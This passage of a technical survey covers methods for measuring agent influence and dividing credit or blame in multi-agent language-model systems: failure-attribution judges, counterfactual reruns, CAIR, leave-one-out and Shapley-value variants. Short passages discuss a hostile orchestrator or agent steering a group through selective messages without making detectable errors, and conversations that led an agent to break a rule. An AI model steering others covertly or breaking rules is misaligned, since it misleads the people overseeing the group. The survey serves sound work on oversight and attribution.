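In 2019, Natasha Jaques and colleagues proposed a measure that comes closer to causation. They rewarded reinforcement-learning agents for influencing one another. To measure agent A's influence on agent B, they compared B's probabilities for its next action, given what A did, with the average of B's probabilities over everything A might have done. The influence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these two distributions, which measures how much they differ.

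Suppose B approves a release 20% of the time after A objects and 80% of the time after A approves, and A is equally likely to do either. B's average approval rate is 50%. When A objects, its influence is $0.2\log_2(0.2/0.5) + 0.8\log_2(0.8/0.5)$, or about 0.28 bits. A log contains only what A did, so this calculation also needs a model of B that can supply B's probabilities if A had done the opposite.

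### Judges that read a failed run

Another approach is to give a language model the log of a failed run and ask which agent was responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with the Who&When benchmark, which has 184 labelled failures from 127 groups of agents. Each label identifies the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The agent that made it is pivotal in the sense used earlier, but the labels rest on human judgement about what would have happened. Three experts spent 84 hours on them and were unsure of 15–30% of their labels.

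GPT-4o, acting as the judge, was best at naming the agent that caused a failure when it saw the whole log at once, and was right 53.5% of the time. Random guessing would be right 29% of the time for the automatically generated teams and 12% for the hand-built one. GPT-4o was best at finding the exact step when it saw the log one step at a time, but was right only 14.2% of the time. Although judgments about single failures were often wrong, every method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause of failures in the hand-built system, which may be enough for a developer deciding what to fix.

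Accuracy has since risen considerably. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reached 72.3% for the agent and 52.7% for the step, using GLM-5.2. The newer model accounts for only part of the gain, since GLM-5.2 scored 62.5% and 17.9% when given the whole log at once. DeFA first has the model map which steps used the output of earlier steps. It then marks possible errors and traces whether later agents adopted, amplified or corrected them. Without these traced links in the final judgement, accuracy on the step fell to 40.2%. Accuracy on the step remains low for long runs, at 17.2% in logs of 33 to 130 steps.

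Results are better on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed, so the labels come from an intervention. On a sample of 300 text runs, DeFA found the exact step 80.3% of the time, and it named the right agent in 85.4% of the runs scored on naming the agent.

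Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, found that some of these logs reveal which step was inserted. In 636 of 811 runs of one system, the inserted step was the only one that did not match the orchestrator's own record of its instructions. After removing the fields that revealed the step, they still found it 81% of the time on that system, compared with 31% and 54% for finding the right step on the two parts of the original benchmark. Inserted errors thus seem easier to find than natural ones, and the scores on Who&When Pro probably overstate how well judges would do on ordinary failures.

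*BLADE* also checks whether each agent used its sources correctly. In one run, a program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. An agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. Tracing the answer back to its source would lead past the agent that introduced the error. Adding these checks raised accuracy on the step by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points over using a map of dependencies alone.

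These judges examine only failures, so they provide no evidence about which agents steer a group when it succeeds. They also look for mistakes, and an agent that steers a group through well-argued but selective messages may never make any.

### Why agreement in a log can mislead

Agents built on the same model may agree without influencing one another. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They had groups of 30 agents, running on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3, discuss climate change, vaccines or gun control. Adding a constant pull towards one shared opinion to the Friedkin–Johnsen model cut its error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%.

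The weight on an agent's own first opinion never exceeded 0.04. For several combinations of model and topic, a version with no influence between agents was the most accurate on at least one measure. Giving each link its own listening weight improved the fit to the original runs but helped little or not at all on new ones, so a ranking of individual agents based on those weights would be mostly noise. The prompts reminded the agents of their assigned stance throughout, and the estimates might differ under other prompts.

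A shared leaning is especially hard to tell apart from a stubborn agent because, within one run, both exert a constant pull in the same direction. Running the group several times with the stubborn agent taking different positions can separate them. So can running each agent on the same question with no incoming messages, since any drift that remains cannot come from its neighbours. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) separates conformity from a built-in leaning in another way, using identical agents with yes-or-no opinions on a grid.

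Similar agents may also choose to link to one another. Two agents that both post about cryptocurrency may follow each other for that reason, and later both react to the same fall in prices. If one posts first, a lagged measure will record this as influence on the other. Hashemi and Macy, in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, studied 7 million posts and interactions among 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a social network for language models. They found both social influence and a tendency for similar agents to connect. An experimenter can keep similar agents from choosing each other by assigning the links at random, as Probine and colleagues did, but the agents' shared leaning will remain.

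Relays also make influence hard to attribute. Suppose A's messages reach C only through B, which passes them on faithfully. A's messages will predict what C writes later, so an analyst who compares only A and C will attribute the influence to A. If the analyst also controls for B's messages, A's apparent influence on C disappears and all of it is attributed to B. Either result could be useful, since the messages came from A but B could have blocked them. To tell the two roles apart, an analyst needs the exposure network and a comparison of what B received with what it sent.

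Choosing at random which posts an agent sees can help with all of these problems. In the experiments by Probine and colleagues, software randomly chose a few earlier posts from an agent's neighbours to show the agent before it wrote its next one. If a log records those choices, an analyst can compare what the agent wrote after seeing a particular neighbour's post with what it wrote when that post was not chosen. The agent's own leanings and its similarity to the neighbour are the same on average in both cases, so a consistent difference is evidence of influence. An analyst can't make this comparison with an ordinary transcript, in which every agent reads everything.

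## Testing influence by changing or removing an agent

As well as randomising what an agent reads, a developer who controls the whole group can remove the agent, replace it or make it say something else, then run the group again and compare the outcomes. If nothing else changed, a consistent difference is evidence of that agent's influence. This works even when the agents share a leaning or one is completely stubborn, two cases in which logs can mislead.

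### Removing an agent or replacing its message

Suppose the security reviewer in the release team approves an update. A developer could test the effect of that approval by deleting the reviewer, or by keeping it and substituting another message it might have written. In reruns, the update goes out 90% of the time after an approval, 30% after an objection, and 50% without the reviewer. If the reviewer is equally likely to approve or object, the average with the reviewer present is 60%. Compared with that average, an approval raises the chance of release by 30 percentage points and an objection lowers it by 30. Compared with the runs without the reviewer, an approval raises it by 40 points and an objection lowers it by 20.

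Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Trace Is the State* that deletion generally has this problem when later agents read the message. Deletion measures the value of the agent's presence, which shifts the score of every message the agent could have sent by the same amount (ten points here). More reruns don't reduce the shift. The ranking of the reviewer's possible messages stays the same, but each agent has its own shift, so comparisons between agents can be wrong.

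An alternative method, C3, restores the run to the moment before a message, substitutes another message from the same agent, and lets all the later agents respond afresh. The test used a team in which one agent plans and another writes the solution. With four reruns per message, C3's ranking of the possible messages had a correlation of 0.69 with a ranking from 16 reruns. Two separate 16-rerun rankings had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 had little room to score higher. A model trained on the same runs to predict the messages' values reached 0.29.

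Such a rerun is exact, apart from sampling noise, if the log contains everything that affects what happens next, including tool results, memory and the choice of the next speaker. Random components can be resampled, which adds noise but no bias. If a step depended on something that can't be restored from the log, such as a web page that has since changed, the rerun is no longer guaranteed to be exact.

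*Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) uses a shorter rerun that ends with the receiving agent's answer. This measures realised influence on that agent, but that influence may not affect the group's outcome.

The result of deleting an agent also depends on which agent, if any, takes over its work. In *PublicAgent* (2025), a system that answers questions from public data, the orchestrator took over. Across five models, versions without the analysis agent lost 76–100% of comparisons with the full system, and versions without the agent that finds data lost 79.5–98%. These figures show how much a specialist adds over an orchestrator doing the same work. If no other agent can do the work, deletion mostly tests whether the group can run at all.

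### How many reruns are enough

Comparing one run with an agent to one run without it shows little about the agent's influence, because language models choose their words partly at random. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) gave coding agents the same 500 software problems ten times in each of twelve configurations. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, did not help.

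Small differences appear early and then grow. In one pair of runs, the agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). The agent then planned to "search" for a piece of code in the first run and to "check" the source in the second. It put its fix in the wrong place and failed in the first run, but succeeded in the second.

The number of runs needed for each version of a system is roughly

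$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between identical runs and $\delta$ is the difference to be detected. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With the typical $\sigma$ of 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found, a two-point difference takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark and a one-point difference takes 36.

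Those experiments used single agents, but a larger group doesn't necessarily need more reruns for each message. For C3, the variance of a message's score is $\frac{\sigma^2}{c}\cdot\frac{n}{n-1}$, where $n$ is now the number of alternative messages, $c$ is the number of reruns for each alternative, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the outcome once the message is fixed. This formula doesn't include the number of agents. In workflows with 2 to 10 decision points, Chen and colleagues measured noise that was 0.90 to 1.07 times what the formula predicts. Testing every agent still takes more reruns in total in a larger group, because there are more messages to test.

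Many published ablations run each version only once, so their results can be pure noise. *CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) describes four agents that help diagnose rare diseases. Only one of them can change the ranking of candidate diseases, yet rerunning the system without some of the others moved the share of patients whose correct diagnosis ranked first by up to 2.4 points.

Unchanged control runs are the best protection against this mistake. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, saved the state of 30 Werewolf games at the start of each day and replayed the days. In some replays they reworded one speaker's messages while keeping the content, and in the controls they changed nothing. The controls differed from the original games in 14.2% of the other players' votes and 9.3% of night actions, differences that could otherwise have been mistaken for effects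 of the speaker's style. Rewording shifted these figures by about four percentage points at most, and no effect was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

### CAIR: altering each agent's output

Giloni, Picardi and colleagues (2025), in *CAIR*, built a ranking tool around altered messages. The name stands for Counterfactual-based Agent Influence Ranker. It doesn't need a correct answer to score against, so it also works for tasks such as writing a story. A developer supplies at least one representative request for each function of the workflow, and CAIR does the following for each request:

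1. It runs the workflow normally and records what every agent received and wrote.
2. A language model rewrites one agent's output to be as different as possible while remaining a valid response to the same input. The rest of the workflow then runs again.
3. CAIR converts the old and new final outputs into embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning. The *final-output change* is one minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings.
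4. It measures the change in the agent's own output in the same way. It multiplies this by the fraction of the agent calls still to come, counting the altered one, and subtracts the result from the final-output change.
5. It measures the *workflow change*, which is the number of edits that would turn the original sequence of agents into the new one.
6. The agent's score is 0.6 times the corrected output change plus 0.4 times the workflow change. If an agent ran more than once, CAIR keeps its highest score.

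Suppose CAIR changes the output of the second agent in a chain of four by 0.4, and the final output changes by 0.5. Three of the four calls are still to come, so the corrected change is $0.5 - \tfrac{3}{4}(0.4) = 0.2$. The same agents run in the same order, so the workflow change is zero and the score is $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$.

It makes sense to correct for the size of the alteration, since a drastic rewrite will usually have more effect than a mild one. In their own tests, Jiang and colleagues instead planted false content at three set strengths. CAIR's correction, however, also favours agents near the end of a chain. If changing any agent's output by 0.4 also changed the final output by 0.4, the first agent in the chain of four would score $0.4 - 0.4 = 0$ before weighting, and the last would score $0.4 - 0.1 = 0.3$. Giloni and colleagues observed that every method they tried ranked later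 agents higher in sequential workflows. For CAIR, the formula probably explains some of that.

Altering every output is too slow to do while a user waits. A workflow with $J$ agent calls needs about $J(J+1)/2$ calls for the full analysis. A workflow with 13 agent calls needed 91, which took 24 minutes. Giloni and colleagues estimate that analyzing 15 requests with 70 agent calls each would take about a week. CAIR therefore does this analysis in advance. When a new request arrives, it finds the stored request with the most similar embedding and uses its ranking of the agents. This is fast enough to choose which agents' outputs to put through safety filters.

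### How well CAIR's rankings did

The test covered 30 workflows with a total of 230 functions, for tasks such as suggesting gifts or planning trips. Ten workflows were sequential, ten had an orchestrator, and ten had a router that sent each request down one of three chains. The table gives the percentage of functions for which each method's top agent, or its top two in either order, matched a reference ranking.

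| Workflows | Top agent: betweenness | Top agent: eigenvector | Top agent: CAIR | Top two: betweenness | Top two: eigenvector | Top two: CAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 29 | 48 | 35 | 42 | 57 | 84 |
| Orchestrator | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 66 |
| Router | 0 | 0 | 93 | 0 | 0 | 93 |
| Overall | 43 | 49 | 76 | 14 | 19 | 81 |

In the orchestrator workflows, every method ranked the orchestrator first, which a developer could have predicted. Centrality could not distinguish between the other agents, because they all occupy the same position in the network. It also did badly with routers, where the agents that matter change depending on the request but the network diagram stays the same.

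Eigenvector centrality beat CAIR at picking the top agent in sequential workflows, by 48% to 35%. An agent's position explains more of its influence when the same agents always run in the same order. Some of the gap could also be chance, since there were only ten such workflows. CAIR was clearly better at finding the top two agents.

All these percentages depend on the reference ranking, which is a fitted proxy for a true ranking that nobody knows. Giloni and colleagues ran each function 150 times and represented each agent by the difference between what it received and what it wrote. They then fitted a model that predicts the final output from these differences, and ranked agents by how much they contributed to the prediction. None of those runs altered anything, so the reference has the usual weaknesses of evidence from logs, which makes it an odd standard for judging an intervention.

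CAIR and the reference disagreed in 70% of the cases checked. Two members of the research team who had not worked directly on CAIR compared the rankings in those cases and preferred CAIR's 58% of the time, which supports CAIR only weakly and the reference even less.

CAIR also measures only how much the final output changes, not whether it gets better or worse. Two gift lists with no items in common may be equally good, while changing a release decision from "approve" to "do not approve" may barely change the embedding.

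### The same groups under four interventions

In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether different interventions identify the same agents as influential. They removed agents, asked a language model to imagine the removal, replaced the model an agent runs on, or used software to improve an agent's prompt. When replacing the model, they switched from GPT-5.4 to the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B and kept the agent's role, prompt and tools.

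The four benchmarks were PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft), WorkBench (office tasks), BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed set of documents) and LiveCodeBench (competitive programming). Each group had four or five workers. The workers didn't communicate in the independent arrangement, and each was linked to every other in the decentralised one. The centralised arrangement linked each worker only to an orchestrator, and the hybrid one added links between workers. Lu and colleagues estimated the effects on 100 tasks per benchmark, with three runs of every configuration.

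Each effect is a Shapley value, meaning it is averaged over all combinations of changes to the other agents. In every group that had an orchestrator, removing it lowered the success rate more than removing any other agent, by 16 to 34 percentage points. Replacing the orchestrator's model generally changed the success rate by between −4 and +3 points. The orchestrator had no tools for acting on the task; it planned, sent guidance and wrote the final answer. The groups needed some agent to do this, but a different model could do it about as well.

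The Coder on LiveCodeBench was more important than its position would suggest. It was the only agent that could edit the program, and removing it lowered success by 62 to 64 points in the groups without an orchestrator. Replacing its model also lowered success in every arrangement. But improving its prompt added only 2 to 3 points, so an agent can be critical to a group and still have little room for improvement.

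Lu and colleagues measured how concentrated these effects were using a normalised *attribution entropy*, which is 1 if every agent has the same effect and 0 if only one agent has any effect. The table gives the figures for centralised groups, then hybrid groups.

| Benchmark | Removal | Imagined removal | Model replacement | Prompt improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.42 / 0.42 | 0.93 / 0.82 | 0.81 / 0.73 |
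| WorkBench | 0.74 / 0.67 | 0.72 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.76 / 0.82 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.63 / 0.58 | 0.16 / 0.13 | 0.83 / 0.90 | 0.86 / 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.46 / 0.50 | 0.75 / 0.66 | 0.75 / 0.80 |

Removal gave a more concentrated result than replacement in all eight cases. The pattern is less consistent without an orchestrator. For decentralised groups on PlanCraft, removal scored 0.71 and replacement 0.47.

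Entropy can be high even when influence is not widely shared, because it uses each agent's share of the total effect and ignores the size of that total and whether the effects were good or bad. The median effect of replacing an agent's model was only 1.2 points, compared with 2.6 for removing an agent, and 46% of replacements helped. Some of the evenness seen when models were replaced may therefore be noise spread over agents with little influence.

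Replacement scores also depend on the substitute. In a separate test on PlanCraft, replacing an agent with one running on Llama-3.2-3B was much like removing it, because the substitute produced almost no useful actions. Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results.

### Leave-one-out

Among methods that actually intervene on agents, leave-one-out takes the least compute. It changes one agent at a time and leaves the others unchanged. For a group of six, it needs seven configurations, including the original group. Trying every combination needs 63. Lu and colleagues found that leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens, depending on the benchmark and the intervention.

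Leave-one-out rankings were similar to those from Shapley values, with average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82 across the four interventions. The two methods agreed most when one agent was essential, because both identify such an agent. The remaining disagreements had little practical effect. When Lu and colleagues changed agents in order of rank, using the leave-one-out ranking instead of the Shapley ranking lowered the average success rate by 0.4 points.

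Leave-one-out can also find agents that a group would be better off without. On WorkBench, removing the agent with the most favourable removal score raised success on 200 new tasks by 3.5 points and cut token use by 26.5%. The same approach lowered success on BrowseComp-Plus.

The method's main weakness is that an agent scores close to zero if another agent can do the same job. Messages can also substitute for each other. Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, studied conversations that led an agent to break a rule. Violations still occurred in 45% of cases after the single most necessary message was removed, and in 6% after a selected group of messages was removed. A method has to test agents or messages in combination to detect this redundancy.

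### Asking a judge to imagine the removal

Having a language model predict what would happen without an agent takes fewer tokens than actually removing the agent, about a fifth as many on PlanCraft. Lu and colleagues compared these predictions with real removals for every combination of agents.

On individual PlanCraft tasks, the judges were wrong 30–52% of the time, mostly because they predicted that a reduced group would succeed when it failed. For centralised groups, the squared error of GPT-5.4's predictions was about 40 times that of always guessing the average. The smaller GPT-5-mini was often more accurate. Having it critique its own answer, follow a rubric or vote over several attempts gave no consistent improvement.

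The judges were better at ordering the combinations than at predicting their success rates. For centralised groups on PlanCraft, the judges' rankings correlated with the real ones at 0.67 to 0.80, not far below the 0.76 to 0.86 between repeated sets of real removals. But the correlations were close to zero for hybrid groups on the same benchmark. For independent agents on BrowseComp-Plus, they were around −0.75, so the judges had the order mostly backwards.

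The judges did best with independent agents on LiveCodeBench, where they correctly predicted that a group without its Coder would produce nothing. A judge can apparently recognise an obviously indispensable agent, but it is much less reliable at predicting how the remaining agents would adapt, which is usually the reason for running the experiment.

### What "important" means under each intervention

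Each test measures a different kind of importance. Removing an agent shows whether the group can do without it. Replacing its model shows whether its job depends on the current model's abilities. Improving its prompt shows whether it has room to do better, and CAIR's rewriting shows whether the agent's content carries through to the result.

Using one kind of score for another purpose can lower a group's success rate. When Lu and colleagues chose one agent per group to receive a better prompt, choosing by removal score led to success on 44.2% of tasks, while choosing by the leave-one-out effect of the better prompt led to success on 48.0%.

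An agent's importance also depends on which outcome the developer measures. Lu and colleagues replaced the models of individual agents in MDTeamGPT, a group of agents that gives medical consultations. Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered the group's medical ethics score by 8 points and its diagnostic accuracy by 1 point. Replacing the specialist's model raised the ethics score by 6 points and slightly lowered accuracy. The accuracy test had only 100 questions, so a one-point change is a single question, but the ethics changes are large enough to suggest that different agents matter for the two goals.

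None of these interventions makes an agent try to mislead the others. CAIR's rewritten outputs come closest, but they are still valid responses to the agent's input. An orchestrator's removal score measures how badly the group does without one. A hostile orchestrator would keep the group running and could change the group's conclusions, so a removal score may be a poor guide to how much damage a hostile orchestrator could do.

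## Dividing responsibility for an outcome among agents

Suppose agents A and B independently find the same bug, and either report would be enough to stop a faulty release. Removing either agent alone changes nothing, because the other's report remains, so one-at-a-time removal gives both a score of zero, even though the release would have gone out without both reports. The Shapley value avoids this problem by also considering what each agent would add if the other were absent.

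### Adding agents in every order

If agents A and B join the group one at a time, the first to join stops the release and the second adds nothing. Each agent is first in one of the two possible orders, so averaging over the orders gives each a value of one half.

For a group of $n$ agents, let $v(S)$ be the outcome, such as a success rate, when only the agents in the subset $S$ take part. Agent $i$'s Shapley value is

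$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(B_i^{\pi}\text{ with } i\big) - v\big(B_i^{\pi}\big)\Big].$$

The sum runs over all $n!$ orders $\pi$ of the agents, and $B_i^{\pi}$ is the set of agents that come before $i$ in that order. The term in brackets is the value agent $i$ adds by joining them. In the Shapley–Shubik index, $v(S)$ is 1 if the agents in $S$ can win the vote together and 0 if they can't.

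The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms. *Efficiency* means that the agents' values add up to the difference between the whole group's result and the result with no agents. *Symmetry* gives the same value to any two agents that add the same amount to every subset. A *dummy* agent, which never adds anything, gets zero. *Linearity* means that if the outcome is the sum of two scores, such as one for accuracy and one for style, an agent's value is the sum of its values for the two scores.

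Leave-one-out violates the efficiency axiom. In the bug example, it assigns no credit for stopping the release, even though the agents did stop it. If stopping the release had required both reports, leave-one-out would give each agent full credit, for a total of two.

The Shapley value is one half in that case as well, so it can't show whether A and B could replace each other or the group needed both. Their leave-one-out scores would be zero if they could replace each other and one if the group needed both. Leave-one-out is therefore more useful to a developer who wants to know whether losing one agent would change the outcome, even though the Shapley value is better for dividing credit.

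A Shapley value can also be negative, which means the agent makes the outcome worse on average. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose using Shapley values as rewards for training groups of agents, but ran no experiments. They argue that this would discourage copying, because duplicating another agent's work earns almost no credit. The bug example is a counterexample, because B earns half the credit for a report that A also made. If the developer adds a copy of A, each of the three agents gets one third of the credit, so A and its copy together get two thirds.

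Lu and colleagues discuss two variants of the Shapley value that take account of how the group is organised. One, the Owen value, divides the agents into teams and considers only orders in which the members of each team join one after another. If A and its copy form one team, the team gets one half and each copy gets one quarter, so copying A no longer increases its total share. This could be useful for groups that run several copies of one model.

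The Myerson value takes account of which agents can communicate. Suppose two agents each hold half of an answer and can exchange messages only through a third agent, the relay. If the analyst assumes that the two could combine their halves without the relay, each gets half the credit and the relay gets none. Under the Myerson value, the two cannot combine their halves without the relay, so each of the three agents gets a third. A relay's credit depends heavily on what the analyst assumes would happen without it.

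### Four models in an auction

A group of $n$ agents has $2^n$ subsets, so testing all of them is practical only for small groups. Four agents have 15 non-empty subsets, while twenty have more than a million.

Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, calculated Shapley values for four Qwen3 models, with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, that competed for search and coding tasks. For each task, every model bid by submitting a short plan, and all four scored every plan. A formula that weighed each plan's estimated value against its estimated cost determined the winner, which then carried out its plan. In the full version, models cheaper than the provisional winner could revise their plans after seeing winning and losing plans from similar tasks.

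Removing a model took it out of the bidding, the judging and the memory of past auctions. Without the memory, the largest model had the highest Shapley value at every level of difficulty. Its share of the credit ranged from 29% on the easiest coding tasks to 66% on the hardest. Yet the auction did not always select it most often, and Alazraki and colleagues attribute this difference between credit and selection to its work as a judge.

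Adding the memory moved credit towards the smaller models. On the hardest coding tasks, the largest model's share fell to 30%, below the 14-billion-parameter model's 34%. The smallest model carried out about 5% of the coding tasks but received between 9% and 26% of the credit, depending on the tasks' difficulty.

Judging may not explain all of this. The Shapley value also depends on how well the auction would do with only the smallest model in it. On the easiest coding tasks, that model succeeded 92% as often as the largest when each worked alone. If all four models can do a task, each will get about a quarter of the credit, whichever of them does it. Removing a model from the judging but not from the rest of the auction would show how much its judgements contribute.

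### Extreme events in simulated societies

For larger groups, analysts estimate Shapley values by sampling. They add the agents one at a time in a random order and record how much each addition changes the outcome. They repeat this with other random orders and average the changes for each agent. With $M$ orders and $n$ agents, this takes about $M \times n$ evaluations instead of $2^n$.

Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, used sampling to find which agents drove extreme events in three simulated societies. Ten agents decided whether to work and spend in an economy, ten traded an index in a financial market, and twenty liked, disliked or ignored posts on a social network. An extreme event occurred when a measure of risk crossed a threshold set by experts. The measure was the unpredictability of inflation in the economy, the unpredictability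 of returns in the market, and the spread of beliefs on the social network.

One method gives a Shapley value to each action and then adds up the values of each agent's actions. To evaluate a subset of actions, software replays those actions and replaces all the others with ones that experts have marked as safe.

In simulations with only 20 actions, the estimates could be compared with exact values. The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores are in the same proportions. The average similarity ranged from 0.66 to 0.98 with ten samples, depending on the model and simulation, and was above 0.99 with 1,000 samples. The main simulations averaged roughly 270 to 410 actions, too many for an exact comparison, so estimates from 1,000 samples may have been less accurate there.

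Tang and colleagues conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives extreme events. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents contribute equally and approaches 1 when one agent in a large group contributes everything. The coefficient averaged 0.43 to 0.61 in the economy and the market, and 0.33 to 0.40 on the social network. It would be 0.5 if half the agents contributed equally and the other half contributed nothing. The concentration is therefore moderate, and "a small subset" overstates it, especially for the social network.

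In the simulated economy, most of the risk had built up with 46–79% of the run still to go, on average, so an agent can do most of its damage long before anything looks wrong. In the other two simulations, the risk usually formed just before the event.

The researchers tested the scores by replacing the ten highest-scoring actions, which reduced the risk in the market simulation by 51–78%, depending on the model. Replacing ten random actions had effects ranging from an 8% fall to a 5% rise. Asking a language model to pick the dangerous actions worked about as badly as choosing at random. Across all the simulations and models, Shapley values gave the largest reduction in risk in 24 of 30 comparisons.

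Replacing the highest-scoring actions did not always reduce the risk, however. In the economy with Qwen-Plus, replacing the top three raised it by 32%. An action can add risk on average across many subsets of actions and still reduce it in the combination that actually occurred.

The replay also froze the agents' reactions, which is a more serious problem for finding agents that steer others. Suppose one trader's sale frightens a second trader into selling. When the software replaces the first sale, the second still goes ahead, so the first trader gets no credit for causing it. The scores measure each action's direct effect on the economy, market or network and miss influence that works by changing another agent's decisions. The deletion test used the same replay, so it could not detect this problem. C3, which restores a run and lets later agents respond afresh, does capture such influence,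 but it needs new model calls for every change.

### Estimating credit from one run

Jiang and colleagues' method needs no reruns. A language model reads the record of one run and identifies which agents' content each part of the result depended on. The algorithm, SLIC (Semantic Logic Inversion for Contribution), produces a score called the *Semantic Shapley Value*.

In their medical example, a group earns 10 points for a diagnosis and 20 for a prescription. SLIC divides the points in four steps:

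1. It starts from the parts of the result that earned points and traces their content back through the run. Agent A extracted the patient's details and symptoms. Agent B used them to diagnose a heart attack and to work out that the patient needed a reduced dose. Agent C reached the same diagnosis directly from the original notes. Agent D combined the diagnosis and the dose into a prescription.
2. It finds the *minimal supports* of each part, which are the smallest sets of agents whose content is enough to produce it. For the diagnosis, these are A and B together, or C alone. The prescription needs D, a diagnosis from either route, and A and B for the dose.
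3. It removes redundant conditions, a step known as *absorption*. The prescription already needs A and B for the dose, and those two can also supply the diagnosis. C therefore drops out, leaving A, B and D.
4. It calculates Shapley values from these conditions. C completes the diagnosis in four of the six possible orders of A, B and C, so it gets 6.67 of the 10 points. A and B complete it in one order each and get 1.67. The 20 points for the prescription divide equally among A, B and D.

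A and B each end up with 8.33 points, and C and D with 6.67 each. Absorption also prevents an agent from earning credit just for rewording evidence that a later agent could use in its original form.

SLIC calculates the values in step 4 without listing the orders. It writes each condition as a polynomial in which $x_A$ is 1 if A takes part and 0 if it doesn't. The diagnosis becomes $x_Ax_B + x_C - x_Ax_Bx_C$. SLIC then divides each term's coefficient equally among the agents in that term, so A's share is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac16$.

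Jiang and colleagues compared SLIC with exhaustive Shapley values on 50 medical questions, each answered by three agents. SLIC's rankings had a correlation of 0.814 with the exhaustive rankings, compared with 0.575 for leave-one-out and 0.479 for a language model asked to estimate the shares directly. SLIC used an average of 13.7 model calls per question, 86% fewer than the exhaustive method's 95.9. With four agents, SLIC used 93% fewer calls, but its correlation fell to 0.665.

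The test conditions were favourable to SLIC. The agents worked independently on separate parts of each question, so none could influence another. The test also excluded criteria that the judging model scored inconsistently across repeated runs. In one sample of 206 criteria, the model scored 22% inconsistently for at least one combination of agents.

SLIC also depends on how a language model interprets the text. In one case, two agents each identified the parasitic disease leishmaniasis, and either answer would have earned the points. SLIC credited only the first agent, because the model classed the second agent's answer as too definite for a criterion about what the symptoms "may indicate". SLIC thus missed the kind of redundancy that the Shapley value is supposed to handle.

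Jiang and colleagues also reanalysed 200 runs with four other models in place of Gemini 2.5 Pro. For three of them, fewer than a tenth of the links between pieces of content found by either that model or Gemini were found by both. The rankings of agents were much more stable, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.96, because models that divided the text differently often credited the same agent.

To test the links that SLIC did find, the researchers removed the supposed source of a statement from an agent's input and had the agent write its message again. The statement appeared in only 2% of the new messages, compared with 96% when they reworded the input but kept the source. This is good evidence that most of those links are real, but the test doesn't measure how many links SLIC missed.

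An agent with a low score can still be dangerous. In one workflow, the last agent only merged and formatted the specialists' answers, so its Semantic Shapley Value was very low, but disrupting it could ruin the result.

### Attribution among millions of accounts

Even sampling is slow for a population of millions, because every order adds each agent in turn. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a continuous version of the Shapley value that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. It increases all the agents' recorded activity together, from zero to its actual level, and adds up each agent's contribution along the way. If $z_{i,d}$ is agent $i$'s level on feature $d$, and $f$ is the measure to explain, the agent's attribution is

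$$\phi_i = \sum_d z_{i,d}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_{i,d}}(\tau z)\,d\tau.$$

The derivative is the effect of a small increase in that feature when every agent is at a fraction $\tau$ of its full level. With two agents, if $f$ is the product of their activity levels, each gets half of the total. Aumann–Shapley attribution satisfies the same four axioms as the ordinary Shapley value, but the two can give different numbers.

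With a million accounts, the calculation takes about 9 milliseconds, while drawing 1,000 samples takes about 15 minutes. It is fast because $f$ is a formula applied to recorded data, so no agent has to run again.

The study applied the method to 1.67 million real Bluesky accounts, not language-model agents, over 14 days in April 2026. It measured each topic's "heat" by multiplying the accounts' average reach (based on follower count), posts and replies received, all on logarithmic scales.

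On a technology topic called Mythos, the tenth of accounts with the most followers carried 24% of the attribution. Accounts from the same tenth carried 48% in panels of 100 drawn from the most visible 5% of accounts, which is how someone might choose participants for a small simulation. The share rose mainly because such panels contain more accounts with many followers. Random panels of 100 did not inflate the top accounts' share.

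The paper acknowledges that these percentages don't estimate what the accounts caused. For the heat measure, the formula reduces to the average of an account's shares of the total reach, total posts and total replies. One third of the credit therefore depends only on followers, so an account that never mentioned the topic still gets some. The logarithms also shrink the differences between accounts, so one with a million followers gets only about three times as much credit for reach as one with 100. This may be a large part of the reason ordinary accounts received most of the attribution.

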